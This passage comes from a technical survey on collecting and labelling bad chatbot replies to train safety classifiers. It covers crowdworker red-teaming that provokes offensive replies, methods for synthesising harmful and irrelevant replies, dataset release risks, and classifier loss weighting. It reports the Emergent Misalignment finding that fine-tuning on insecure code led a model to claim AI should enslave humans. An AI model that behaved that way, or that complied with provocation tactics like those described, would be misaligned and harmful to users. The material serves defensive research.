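| Standard | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
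| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The zeros arise because a message only entered a round's collection if the classifiers in use had missed it. Comparing A3 with the standard classifier is more informative because both had the same number of new examples. A3 did far better on rounds 2 and 3 and only slightly worse on standard messages. On Wikipedia comments, training on the workers' tricks raised recall from 0.82 for A0 to 0.86 for A3, but it also produced more false alarms, lowering precision from 0.85 to 0.71.

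These F1 scores come from messages aimed at earlier classifiers, so they do not show how well A3 would handle people trying to fool it. The workers' own scores are better evidence. They averaged 4.56 out of five points in round 1, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3, but their average against A3 rose to 2.89 when they could use a conversation as context. Retraining had made attacks without context harder, but it had not prevented attacks that used context.

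The messages in the final round were shorter, because part of their meaning came from the context. When one speaker said they liked reading more than cooking, a worker replied that reading the menu didn't count. Dinan and colleagues then trained classifiers on these messages too. The best one reached an F1 of 0.66 when given the conversation and 0.59 when given only the last message. Its input marked where the context ended and the message began, and the context helped less without that marking.

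### Flawed messages in operator logs

Logs contain unintentional mistakes, so they might seem a more natural source. Some come from customer service, and others from *Wizard-of-Oz* studies, in which an operator secretly plays the program. Chen and Yu (2022), in *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, looked for errors in ten dialogue datasets, including both kinds. Five experts reviewed 1% of each dataset, or at least 100 dialogues.

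About one dialogue in ten contained an error, but often the error was only in the annotation, such as a missing label. Offensive speech appeared in less than 0.5% of cases. It was more common for crowdworkers to sound unnatural while playing users. These curated datasets are probably cleaner than raw logs. Still, operators who are trying to do a good job produce few offensive replies, so their logs are an inefficient source of them.

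#### Ratings of whole conversations

Researchers can ask participants what they thought of a conversation instead of reading every message. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (Farag, Brand and colleagues, 2023) did this with human operators and chatbots performing the same task. Five postgraduate students acted as operators in 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccination. They tried to help participants understand the opposing view and could search a collection of arguments while they typed. Two chatbots, one drawing on those arguments and the other on Wikipedia, later held 150 conversations each on the same topics. A third chatbot held 50 conversations about holidays as a control.

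Participants rated their conversation from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For "confusing" and "frustrating", lower is better.

| Quality | Operators | Argument chatbot | Wikipedia chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | 6.05 | 5.13 | 4.77 |
| Natural | 5.77 | 3.81 | 3.46 |
| Clear | 6.32 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| Confusing | 2.33 | 3.58 | 4.75 |
| Frustrating | 1.98 | 3.09 | 3.79 |

The ratings clearly separate operators from chatbots, though the chatbot conversations were about five minutes shorter. The ratings would be much less useful for training a reply detector, because each one covers a whole conversation. The operators' conversations averaged about 15 turns, and a "frustrating" score of 6 could come from one terrible reply or ten dull ones. If a developer labelled every reply in a badly rated conversation as bad, many of the labels would be wrong.

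In their comments, participants came closer to naming the fault. One said that a chatbot had given exactly the same answer twice, and another that it changed the topic. But people do not always notice errors. When the Wikipedia chatbot described shingles as the common cold, the participant agreed. The participant afterwards had a higher opinion of the reasons behind the opposing view, so the conversation counted as a success by the study's main measure. Someone would need to mark the sentence about shingles as an error to train a detector to catch it.

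#### Complaints as weak labels

A user's next message can serve as a *weak label*, a cheap but unreliable substitute for an annotator's judgment. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, tried this with Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that talked to the public through Amazon's Alexa. They collected 393,841 examples, each containing a context, the chatbot's reply and the user's response.

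One researcher labelled 3,240 user messages for signs of dissatisfaction, such as criticism, a request to clarify, or an attempt to change the subject or leave. A program scored most other messages by finding the most similar labelled ones and calculating the share that showed dissatisfaction. By this measure, users showed dissatisfaction after 11.6% of the chatbot's replies.

See and Manning then checked 100 random examples by hand. The chatbot had made an error in 53 of them, but only 8 of those errors drew an immediate complaint. A developer who treated silence as approval would have labelled the other 45 faulty replies as acceptable. The weak labels also marked some acceptable replies as faulty, because the system counted requests to end the conversation as dissatisfaction, though every user has to leave eventually.

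They next trained a model to predict dissatisfaction from the context and the reply, before the user responded. Its scores correlated with whether the user had already complained (0.26), but hardly at all with whether the reply contained an error (0.02).

The model was still somewhat useful for choosing between replies to the same context, where the user's mood is the same for every candidate. In 270 contexts, an evaluator compared the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to a random alternative, and preferred the model's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%. The gain is modest and comes from a single evaluator, but it suggests that complaints work better for ranking replies than for flagging bad ones.

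### Unreliable contributors

Chatbot developers can also ask the public to label messages, and some people will do it carelessly or maliciously. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to find the helpers and ignore the "trolls". They took messages from Build it Break it Fix it and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly. In the basic setting, the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

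To find suspicious labels, the team divided the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove single messages where the prediction and label disagreed, or remove every message from a user with too many disagreements. The combined method removed all messages from the worst users and only the suspicious messages from everyone else.

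The table gives the final classifier's error rate, averaged over harmful and harmless messages. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtle harmful messages and always marked them as safe.

| How the team cleaned the data | Basic trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 31% | 21% |
| Removing suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Removing suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Combined method | 12% | 28% |
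| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 8% | 5% |

With only helpers, the error rate was 4%. The combined method recovered most of the loss from basic trolls, because someone who mislabels one message tends to mislabel others. Against gaslight trolls, all three cleaning methods made the results worse. Only 29% of the messages the first method removed were mislabeled. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of subtle harmful messages with correct labels, which gave the checking classifiers little basis for detecting the trolls' wrong labels.

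They also tested a softer version on conversations between the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. It scores a message $x$ by combining how trustworthy it looks, $f(x)$, with the average for the same user's other messages, $\bar{f}$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the message itself counts. Considering the user's other messages improved detection of poor messages here too. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the public's messages to be poor, so a developer who learns from public conversations needs some defence of this kind. Paid contributors seem to be a smaller risk, as Chen and Yu found spam-like activity in less than 2% of cases in their curated datasets.

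A newer problem is that some contributors hand the work to a language model, so the developer doesn't get the human judgement it paid for. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and were reportedly fired for using AI tools. Cross-checking labels may not catch this, since a language model's answers can be consistent and plausible.

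### Privacy and consent

Chat logs may contain things that users would never have told a stranger. Some people shared their feelings openly with Chirpy Cardinal, while others asked whether it was spying on them. Only official members of the university team could read the conversations, so See and Manning could not use crowdworkers as annotators or release the dataset. These limits protected users, but few people labelled the data and outsiders could not check the labels.

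The Wizard-of-Oz method also involves deception, because participants think they are talking to a program. Farag and colleagues had their data collection approved by a university ethics board and anonymised participants' personal information. Participants had at least signed up for research, but people who use a commercial chatbot may not expect anyone to read what they type. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information.

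The workers' privacy is also at stake. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) covers accusations that Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, spied on the people who train AI for it.

### Effects on the workers

Concern about these jobs became widespread after *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described how outsourced workers in Kenya helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The best measurements of psychological harm come from content moderators, who review disturbing posts, images and videos for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators employed by contractors outside the United States, and also studied 45 moderators, data labellers and technical support workers in the United States.

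In both groups of moderators, about 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. In clinical interviews, the American moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, though a sample of 45 makes that ratio very uncertain. Moderators who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously had less severe depression. These rates don't apply directly to people who label chatbot replies, because moderators also see graphic images and video. The comparison group included data labellers, whose jobs did not involve large amounts of graphic content.

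Writing harmful material may do a different kind of damage from reading it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) consider *red-teamers*, people who try to provoke harmful replies from a model so that its makers can fix it. A red-teamer may have to adopt the outlook of a white supremacist and then record what the model said. Pendse and colleagues argue that playing such a role can cause guilt and shame even when no real person is hurt. In an experiment they cite, participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the character wasn't real and even when it communicated only by text. However, the argument relies heavily on comparisons with other activities, and red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their work.

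Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 people from regional South Korean universities, whose students and graduates are stereotyped as less able. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots repeat this stereotype and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. Distress and negative emotion rose sharply, and participants came to think that others valued their group less, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants who had worrying reactions. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many valued the chance to protect people like themselves. The study had no control group and measured emotions only just before and after the task, so it provides little evidence about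 the effects on people who do this work every day.

Kim and colleagues also took unusually thorough precautions to protect participants. Their advertisement warned of offensive content, and they turned away applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. Participants confirmed their consent at the start and could stop at any time and still be paid in full. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards, participants took a break with a breathing exercise, discussed the experience and had access to free counselling.

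Crowdworkers seldom get anything like this. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that they are less likely than employed moderators to have a personnel department or mental health support, and have little recourse if the work harms them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists the lack of mental health protections among its complaints. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that their organisations did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. One said that people labelled harmful content mainly to train automated labelling tools.

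Those tools may still leave the worst of the work to people. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), as machines take over routine annotation, people are increasingly left with the sensitive tasks, including acting out harmful behaviour to test a model. A developer who automates the easy labels could therefore expose fewer people to harmful material but make each remaining job harder. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, supportive teams and training in how to cope.

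## Bad replies produced by models

People asked to write bad replies have to guess how a chatbot goes wrong. Developers can avoid this by collecting a chatbot's own mistakes, either by provoking it or by letting it talk to a copy of itself. They can also have a language model write bad replies by spoiling good ones or by producing examples from written rules.

### Provoking a chatbot

In Build it Break it Fix it, crowdworkers wrote the offensive messages themselves. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, asked crowdworkers to draw such messages out of a chatbot instead:

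1. A worker opened a conversation that ran to 14 messages, counting both sides. The instructions were to talk naturally while trying to get an offensive reply.
2. After each reply, the worker estimated how many people would find it offensive: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or half or more.
3. At least three other workers then read every message from both sides. They marked each one as safe or as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or some other offence.
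4. The team combined the judgements. A reply counted as offensive if the worker in the conversation had chosen "half or more", or if at least half of everyone who judged it had objected to it.

The judgment of the worker in the conversation got this extra weight because participants usually pay closer attention than people who only read. The later raters had to pass a test first. Their agreement on whether a message was offensive was moderate and typical of work on offensive language, at 0.53 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows any number of raters.

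The resulting collection has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. Chatbots wrote only a third of the offensive messages, and the workers wrote the rest while trying to provoke the chatbots. Still, 79% of the conversations contained at least one offensive reply, so the method finds bad replies far faster than random sampling would.

Revised instructions told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of relying on obvious profanity. Under these instructions, the odds that a worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30%. The odds of an offensive reply doubled according to the workers, but rose by only about a fifth according to independent raters. People who are trying to provoke a chatbot may be too ready to think they have succeeded, which is a good reason to have independent raters check the replies afterwards.

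Workers also got better at drawing out offensive replies with practice. The odds of getting one rose by about 15% with each message in a conversation, and also rose from one conversation to the next. Workers who did well in their first conversation tended to take on more. This makes collection efficient, but it may fill the dataset with the favourite tactics of a few practised workers.

The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of their safe ones. A detector trained on these conversations could therefore learn to treat an offensive message as evidence that the reply to it is offensive.

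When Xu and colleagues added the new conversations to a classifier's training data, its F1 for offensive messages in held-out conversations rose from about 0.61 to 0.81. Cutting the training examples down to single messages lowered the score only to 0.78, so the provoked messages helped more than their context did. These scores overstate the benefit of the new data, because the test conversations came from the same collection task. A Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier did little better than guessing when Sun and colleagues tested it on replies that were harmful only in context.

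### Letting agents talk to each other

Chatbots can produce nonsense without the provocation used to elicit offensive replies. For *AutoReply*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) collected nonsensical messages from agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move armies and fleets. The agents were language models fine-tuned on conversations between human players. The researchers had the agents play against each other, and experienced players from their laboratory labelled the messages.

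Of the 5,885 labelled messages, 12% were nonsense. Most of the mistakes look reasonable to an outsider. In one, Russia asks whether Germany is moving in from the Barents Sea, where Germany has no fleet. In another, a player offers support for a move that its pieces cannot support. To spot such mistakes, an annotator has to know the rules, the current position and the conversation so far, which averaged about 140 messages. Generating the games was easier than labelling them, which was slow even for experts. However, no member of the public had to talk to a faulty agent.

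#### Detecting nonsense from the likely response

Shi and colleagues used the labels to test a detector that needs no separate classifier. A dialogue model can estimate how likely any response is, including "I don't understand your message". If that response becomes unusually likely after a message, the message may be nonsense. The researchers first wrote 14 such telltale responses by hand. They then built AutoReply, which searches for them automatically, one token at a time:

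1. For each nonsensical training message, the dialogue model lists the tokens most likely to begin a response.
2. The search keeps tokens that are likely after at least 19 of these messages, because a token that follows only a few of them probably concerns one particular situation.
3. It drops tokens that are nearly as likely after good messages, which removes openings such as "sounds good".
4. It extends the surviving openings in the same way, up to six tokens.

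Each telltale response $r$ then works as a small detector. It votes to flag a message $x$ if

$$P(r \mid x) > t_r$$

where $t_r$ is the highest probability that $r$ reached after any of the good training messages used for comparison. The system flags a message when enough responses vote against it. The test set contained 588 messages, 70 of them nonsense.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
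| 14 handwritten responses | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2,805 responses found by AutoReply | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary trained classifier | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

AutoReply matched the trained classifier on F1, but more than two thirds of its flags were wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest that it may do better than a classifier when examples are scarce. For impossible moves, which had only 79 training examples, AutoReply's F1 was 0.27 and the classifier's was 0.17. However, the test set had just 14 such messages. AutoReply caught three of them with five false alarms, and the classifier caught nine with 80, so the choice depends on whether misses or false alarms matter more. AutoReply's search took about a day on 200 graphics processors.

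Any detector needs enough good examples to rule out coincidental differences between good and bad messages. When the researchers cut the number of good examples from 561 to 50 in one experiment, F1 fell to 0.24 and AutoReply picked "thanks turkey" as a telltale response. Many of the nonsensical messages were addressed to the player for Turkey, but none of the 50 good ones were.

### Making a good reply bad

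Developers who need a particular kind of mistake can produce it deliberately. Sai and colleagues found that random replies are too easy to reject. People can write harder ones, but they charge for it. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) presents two ways to automate the work.

*Mask-and-fill* takes either a good reply, an earlier message from the conversation, or a similar reply from elsewhere, and blanks out at least two stretches of it. A language model then fills the gaps as if the sentence belonged to a different, randomly chosen conversation. In one example, a speaker who is asked whether they enjoyed their hotel stay answers that they enjoyed a lot "at the marriage". The program blocks the original words and makes closely related words much less likely. It also discards results that differ too little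 from the original, since these might still be good replies.

In *keyword-guided generation*, a model writes a new sentence using one to three keywords from the real conversation and the context of a different conversation. Given a question about how long it took to get a license, it might write "We will bring our license and documents," which shares a word with the question but doesn't answer it. In a variant, the program often replaces a keyword with a related word, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

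Lee and colleagues later used GPT-3, a much larger model, for the same task. They gave it two sample conversations, each followed by five irrelevant replies that people had written for DailyDialog++, and then a new conversation. They asked it to write five irrelevant replies containing keywords from the new conversation. When they wrote "negative" instead of "irrelevant", GPT-3 produced gloomy replies.

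Lee and colleagues compared all these methods by training versions of a BERT-based classifier to pick the right reply from six candidates. Every version was trained on random irrelevant replies, and all but one were also trained on harder ones. The table shows how often each version ranked the right reply first, which random guessing would do 17% of the time.

| Harder replies added in training | Wrong candidates written by people | Wrong candidates chosen at random |
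|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 86.5% |
| Keyword-guided | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Mask-and-fill | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3 | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 95.4% | 87.0% |

GPT-3's replies were almost as useful as human ones and cost about a tenth as much, roughly three cents per conversation. None of the methods helped much with random candidates, and adding GPT-3's replies lowered the score of another classifier, ELECTRA, on those candidates by two points.

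The comparison favours GPT-3, because it was imitating replies from the dataset that also supplied the test. On the hard test from PersonaChat, a different dataset, the candidates included a message copied from the conversation. GPT-3's replies raised the score on this test from 32% to 68%, but retrieved replies with similar wording raised it to 64%. On random candidates, GPT-3's replies lowered the score from 82% to 77%.

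In a more realistic test, Gupta and colleagues compared classifiers' scores with people's quality ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them from chatbots. The correlation was 0.30 after training on random replies, 0.34 with mask-and-fill, 0.35 with replies written by people and 0.38 with keyword-guided replies. All four correlations are weak. Replies written by people had helped most on tests written by people, but keyword-guided replies helped most here. Gupta and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imitate some of chatbots' mistakes, such as answering as if one were the other speaker.

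Automatic methods also produce more wrong labels than people do. Raters judged that 4.2% of GPT-3's "irrelevant" replies fitted the conversation, compared with 2.4% for mask-and-fill and 1.4% for people. GPT-3 wrote fitting replies much more often when it was given no examples. Nine sample conversations worked about as well as 9,259 on the harder test, so a developer needs people to write only a few dozen replies. Adding GPT-3's own output to the pool of examples made results worse.

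### Generating from written rules

Harmful replies are harder to make by damaging good ones, because swapping a few words rarely turns a polite answer into dangerous advice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes another approach. Developers write a "constitution" that states in ordinary language what the system should block and allow. Language models then use it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checks prompts and one that checks replies.

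Anthropic did not release its classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* documents an open version of the method in detail, although it covers only prompts (its successor, HaloGuard 2.0, also judges replies). Its developers turned rules into examples as follows:

1. They wrote 46 policies. Of these, 29 cover harmful subjects such as fraud or violence, and 17 cover ordinary ones such as programming or daily life.
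2. They divided the policies into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Without such narrow targets, a model asked for examples of violence tends to repeat a few obvious ones.
3. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with legitimate requests and the requests it most resembles. Arson shares "accelerant" and "ignition point" with fire investigation.
4. A language model wrote a harmful prompt and an acceptable counterpart together. The two shared a topic, style and vocabulary and differed only in what the user wanted.
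5. Programs varied the form of the prompts, for example by adding a fictional frame or unusual formatting. They did this to both harmful and acceptable prompts, so that the form gave no clue to the label.
6. Another model checked the prompts against the policies and rewrote those that had drifted.

The acceptable counterpart in step 4 is meant to keep the classifier from relying on keywords. If every training example that mentions chlorine gas is harmful, a classifier can score well by flagging the words "chlorine gas", and it will then block questions from a historian or a safety officer. A casual question about the weather doesn't correct this, because it doesn't contain those words. Only an acceptable example close to the boundary forces the classifier to use other features. A detector of dangerous chemical advice likewise needs acceptable replies in its training data, such as ones that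 explain how to ventilate a room after a leak.

Ordinary examples are necessary too, because a classifier trained only on sensitive subjects may treat everything as suspicious. The final HaloGuard 1.0 collection has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are acceptable but near the boundary, and 17% are ordinary.

At first, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Translating the safe prompts as well helped but did not solve the problem. On a multilingual test, the smaller of their two models still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the test's group of Indian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The same model's average F1 on seven mainly English tests was 0.91, ahead of the best competitor's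 0.87, but that score is the result of the whole method, so the contribution of the paired examples is unknown.

A generator's own safety training can also spoil the examples it produces. A model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse, and the refusal then enters the dataset as if it were the translation. The developers first noticed this in a Swahili refusal that their English keyword check had missed. They now compare each translation with known refusals by meaning rather than wording.

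#### Specialised subjects

General rules may miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be asking for help with fraud. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around such terms in finance, medicine and law.

The team gathered technical terms from Wikipedia and used GPT-4o to discard those with no obvious harmful use. Three people then reviewed the rest, which left 2,646 terms. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless prompts about each term, using its Wikipedia summary as background. To write the replies, the team chose Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older model with weaker safety training, because they needed one that would comply with harmful requests. A newer model, Gemma 3, wrote refusals.

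Three models from different companies then labelled every prompt and reply as one of 13 kinds of harm or as "unharmful". The team kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. Team members with banking experience checked the financial part of the test set and agreed almost perfectly with the models' labels for replies (kappa of 0.98). But they could already see the labels they were revising, which tends to raise agreement. No doctors or lawyers checked the other two parts.

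Some of the labels look doubtful. In one example labeled harmful, the user asks how to use jury selection to exclude jurors with diverse viewpoints. The reply opens with routine advice on preparing questions for jurors, and someone who read only that part would find little to object to.

The trained detector, also called ExpGuard, reached an F1 of 0.93 on replies in the specialised test, compared with 0.77 for WildGuard, an earlier guard model. The specialised examples seem to explain little of this gain. When Choi and colleagues removed them from training, F1 on prompts fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but F1 on replies fell only from 0.927 to 0.920. One possible reason is that the test replies either comply or refuse, and a detector can often tell these apart without understanding the technical terms, whereas it has to judge a prompt from the jargon alone.

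### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control over content | Label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking a chatbot | High: a full conversation and at least three more raters per message | Real chatbot replies, but to unusually hostile users | Low: workers choose the subject and the chatbot chooses the words | Moderate agreement between raters |
| Letting agents talk to each other | Low to generate, high to label when experts are needed | Real mistakes without provocation, but no human user | Low: 12% of the Diplomacy messages were nonsense | Depends on how well annotators know the subject |
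| Making a good reply bad | About three cents for five replies from GPT-3 | Artificial mistakes, sometimes unlike a chatbot's own | High for shared vocabulary, lower for the type of mistake | 2–4% of replies actually fit |
| Generating from written rules | Low per example, but the rules and checks take a lot of work | Depends on how well the generator imitates real users and chatbots | Very high: developers can fill each subcategory | Mostly checked by other models, which may share the generator's errors |

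The methods that give developers the most control are also the least like what a deployed chatbot does. It is sensible to generate most of the training set but reserve real chatbot replies, labelled by people, for testing. If the test replies are in the same style as the generated training replies, a detector may do well by recognising that style.

Real replies also go out of date. The chatbots that Xu and colleagues provoked in 2020 agreed with insults, which current models seldom do. Written rules are easier to update, because a developer can add a rule and generate new examples when a new kind of harm appears.

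### Releasing the collections

Anyone with a collection of bad replies can use it to train a chatbot as easily as a detector. A chatbot trained on the prompts and replies without the labels learns to output those replies.

The labels can also be misused. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot trained on conversations that a classifier had labelled with styles such as "calm" and "hostile", which lets whoever runs the chatbot choose its style. When workers provoked it for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, 34% of its replies were offensive in the calm setting and 89.5% in the hostile one.

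The damage may spread beyond the subject of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data explained that they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

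Those datasets resemble the bad replies in a collection like ExpGuard's, so a developer who accidentally mixed such replies into a chatbot's training data could do more harm than just teaching it a few bad answers. However, the experiments used fine-tuning sets made up of bad examples, and a few stray ones among millions of good replies would probably matter much less.

The first argument for release is that other researchers can check the work. Sun and colleagues were able to test earlier detectors, and show that they missed contextual harm, because other teams had released them. Xu and colleagues published their conversations and some of their models, arguing that safety research has to be reproducible and that researchers should work on it together. Release also helps smaller developers and researchers, few of whom can pay to collect thousands of conversations that provoke bad replies.

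Withholding a collection may achieve little if anyone can recreate it. Xu and colleagues mostly provoked chatbots that were already public, and Choi and colleagues generated their harmful replies with a model that anyone can download. Releasing insults and irrelevant replies therefore adds little risk. Releasing working instructions for a weapon is more dangerous, because anyone who reads them could use them to cause harm, whether or not they train a model on them.

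Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their data could be misused, and they planned to put the sensitive parts behind a form where users agree to terms of responsible use. A form like this discourages careless use and records who asked for the data, but it can't stop someone who lies or passes on a copy. Developers can reduce the risk further by publishing the rules, the labels and the acceptable examples openly and restricting only the most dangerous replies.

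## Training the classifier

Once developers have labelled replies, they decide how much of the dialogue to give the classifier and how heavily to penalise each kind of error. Some collect extra labels, such as the words that make a reply bad. Developers may not need to train anything, because some guard models now accept a written policy.

### How much of the dialogue to include

The simplest input is the reply alone. This is enough to catch insults, but Sun and colleagues' classifiers for harm that depends on context did much worse without the prompt. Xu and colleagues lost little performance by leaving out the context, probably because more of the bad replies in their collection are openly bad.

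Adding messages from before the prompt seems to bring a smaller gain. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, cut the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations to their last two or four messages, including the one being judged. With 2,000 training examples, their better model reached an F1 of 0.68 on two messages and 0.70 on four. With 80 examples, it reached 0.60 and 0.65. These classifiers are weak, since about 40% of the messages there are offensive and flagging every message would give an F1 of about 0.57.

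Some failures can be detected only by looking far back in the dialogue, such as a reply that contradicts something from twenty messages earlier. A detector can compare the reply with one earlier message at a time or read the whole dialogue. Current guard models accept long dialogues. *RePolicy* (2026) lists a limit of 8,192 tokens for Llama Guard 4 and 32,768 for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. But language models tend to use information in the middle of a long input poorly. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), which concerns chat between players, gives this as one reason for dividing the chat into blocks of 50 lines.

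*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes another way to handle whole dialogues. Its model turns each message into a single vector (a list of numbers), then compares the vectors of up to 64 messages. The computation needed for that comparison grows with the square of the number of messages, rather than the square of the much larger number of tokens. The model also identifies which of the user's messages caused the problem, but it doesn't do this for the chatbot's replies, so developers would have to adapt it to pick out a bad reply.

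The classifier needs the information the annotators had. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports test items such as "Yes, that is the one" that were labeled "unsafe". Annotators had judged them as part of a dialogue, but the classifier received only the fragment, so training could not make the labels predictable.

### The loss and class weights

The classifier is usually a pretrained language model with a small added layer that outputs $p$, its estimate of the probability that the reply is bad. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotators called the reply bad and 0 if they called it acceptable. Training adjusts the model to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over all the examples:

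$$L = -\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms applies to any reply. A bad reply with a score of 0.9 adds a loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, while a bad reply with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. If a reply can be bad in several ways at once, developers calculate one such loss for each kind of flaw and add them together. If exactly one label must apply, they make the model's probabilities for all the labels sum to 1, and the loss is $-\ln$ of the probability of the correct label.

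This loss counts every reply equally, which causes trouble when bad replies are rare. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *SAFECONV*, ended up with 133,153 safe replies and 26,847 unsafe ones, a ratio of about five to one. *Class weighting* multiplies the loss on bad replies by a weight $w$:

$$L_w = -\left[\,w\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Suppose a batch contains one bad reply and five acceptable ones, and the classifier has not yet learned to tell them apart, so it gives all six the same score. The table shows the total loss for two possible scores.

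| | Score of 1/6 | Score of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.79 + 5 × 0.18 = 2.70 | 6 × 0.69 = 4.16 |
| Bad reply weighted by 5 | 5 × 1.79 + 5 × 0.18 = 9.87 | 10 × 0.69 = 6.93 |

If the classifier had to give every reply the same score, the best score without weighting would be 1/6, the share of bad replies. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then flag a reply only on strong evidence that the reply is bad. With a weight of 5 on bad replies, the best score rises to 1/2, so slight evidence is enough to push a reply over the threshold. This raises recall and usually lowers precision.

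Weighting also changes what a score means. If the true probability is $p$, a well-fitted weighted classifier outputs a score $q$ with $w$ times the odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If bad examples are given a weight of 5 in training, a score of 0.5 means a one in six chance that the reply is bad. A developer could flag nearly the same replies by training without weights and lowering the threshold to 1/6. The results differ in practice because weighting gives the bad examples more influence on the model during training. When there are only a few bad examples, a large weight can lead the model to memorise them.

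Developers can instead train on equal numbers of bad and acceptable replies, as Mozes and colleagues did. This shifts the scores in the same way but throws away acceptable replies, including the near-misses that train a classifier not to react to keywords.

### Spans, reasons and rules of thumb

A label for the whole reply doesn't show which words made it bad. Zhang and colleagues had annotators mark those words, called *spans*, in 160,000 short Chinese dialogues from the social network Weibo. Three people annotated each dialogue, and a reply counted as unsafe if any of them objected. The annotators also wrote a safe alternative to each unsafe reply.

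The team trained one model to flag replies and another to mark the spans. The flagging model reached an F1 of 0.75 on unsafe replies, compared with 0.46 for a commercial service from Baidu, though Baidu's service had not been trained on the same data. The span model reached only 0.56.

The researchers tested whether the spans explained the flags by hiding the predicted spans from the flagging model and running it again. Of 1,988 flagged replies, only 283 were still flagged. When they hid the annotators' own spans instead, the number fell to 67. This suggests that the spans usually contain the words that cause a flag. But the researchers did not report hiding an equal number of random words for comparison. Also, when the harm depends on context, the span is often a whole clause or sentence, so hiding it can remove an entire short reply, such as "Why not?", and leave nothing to flag.

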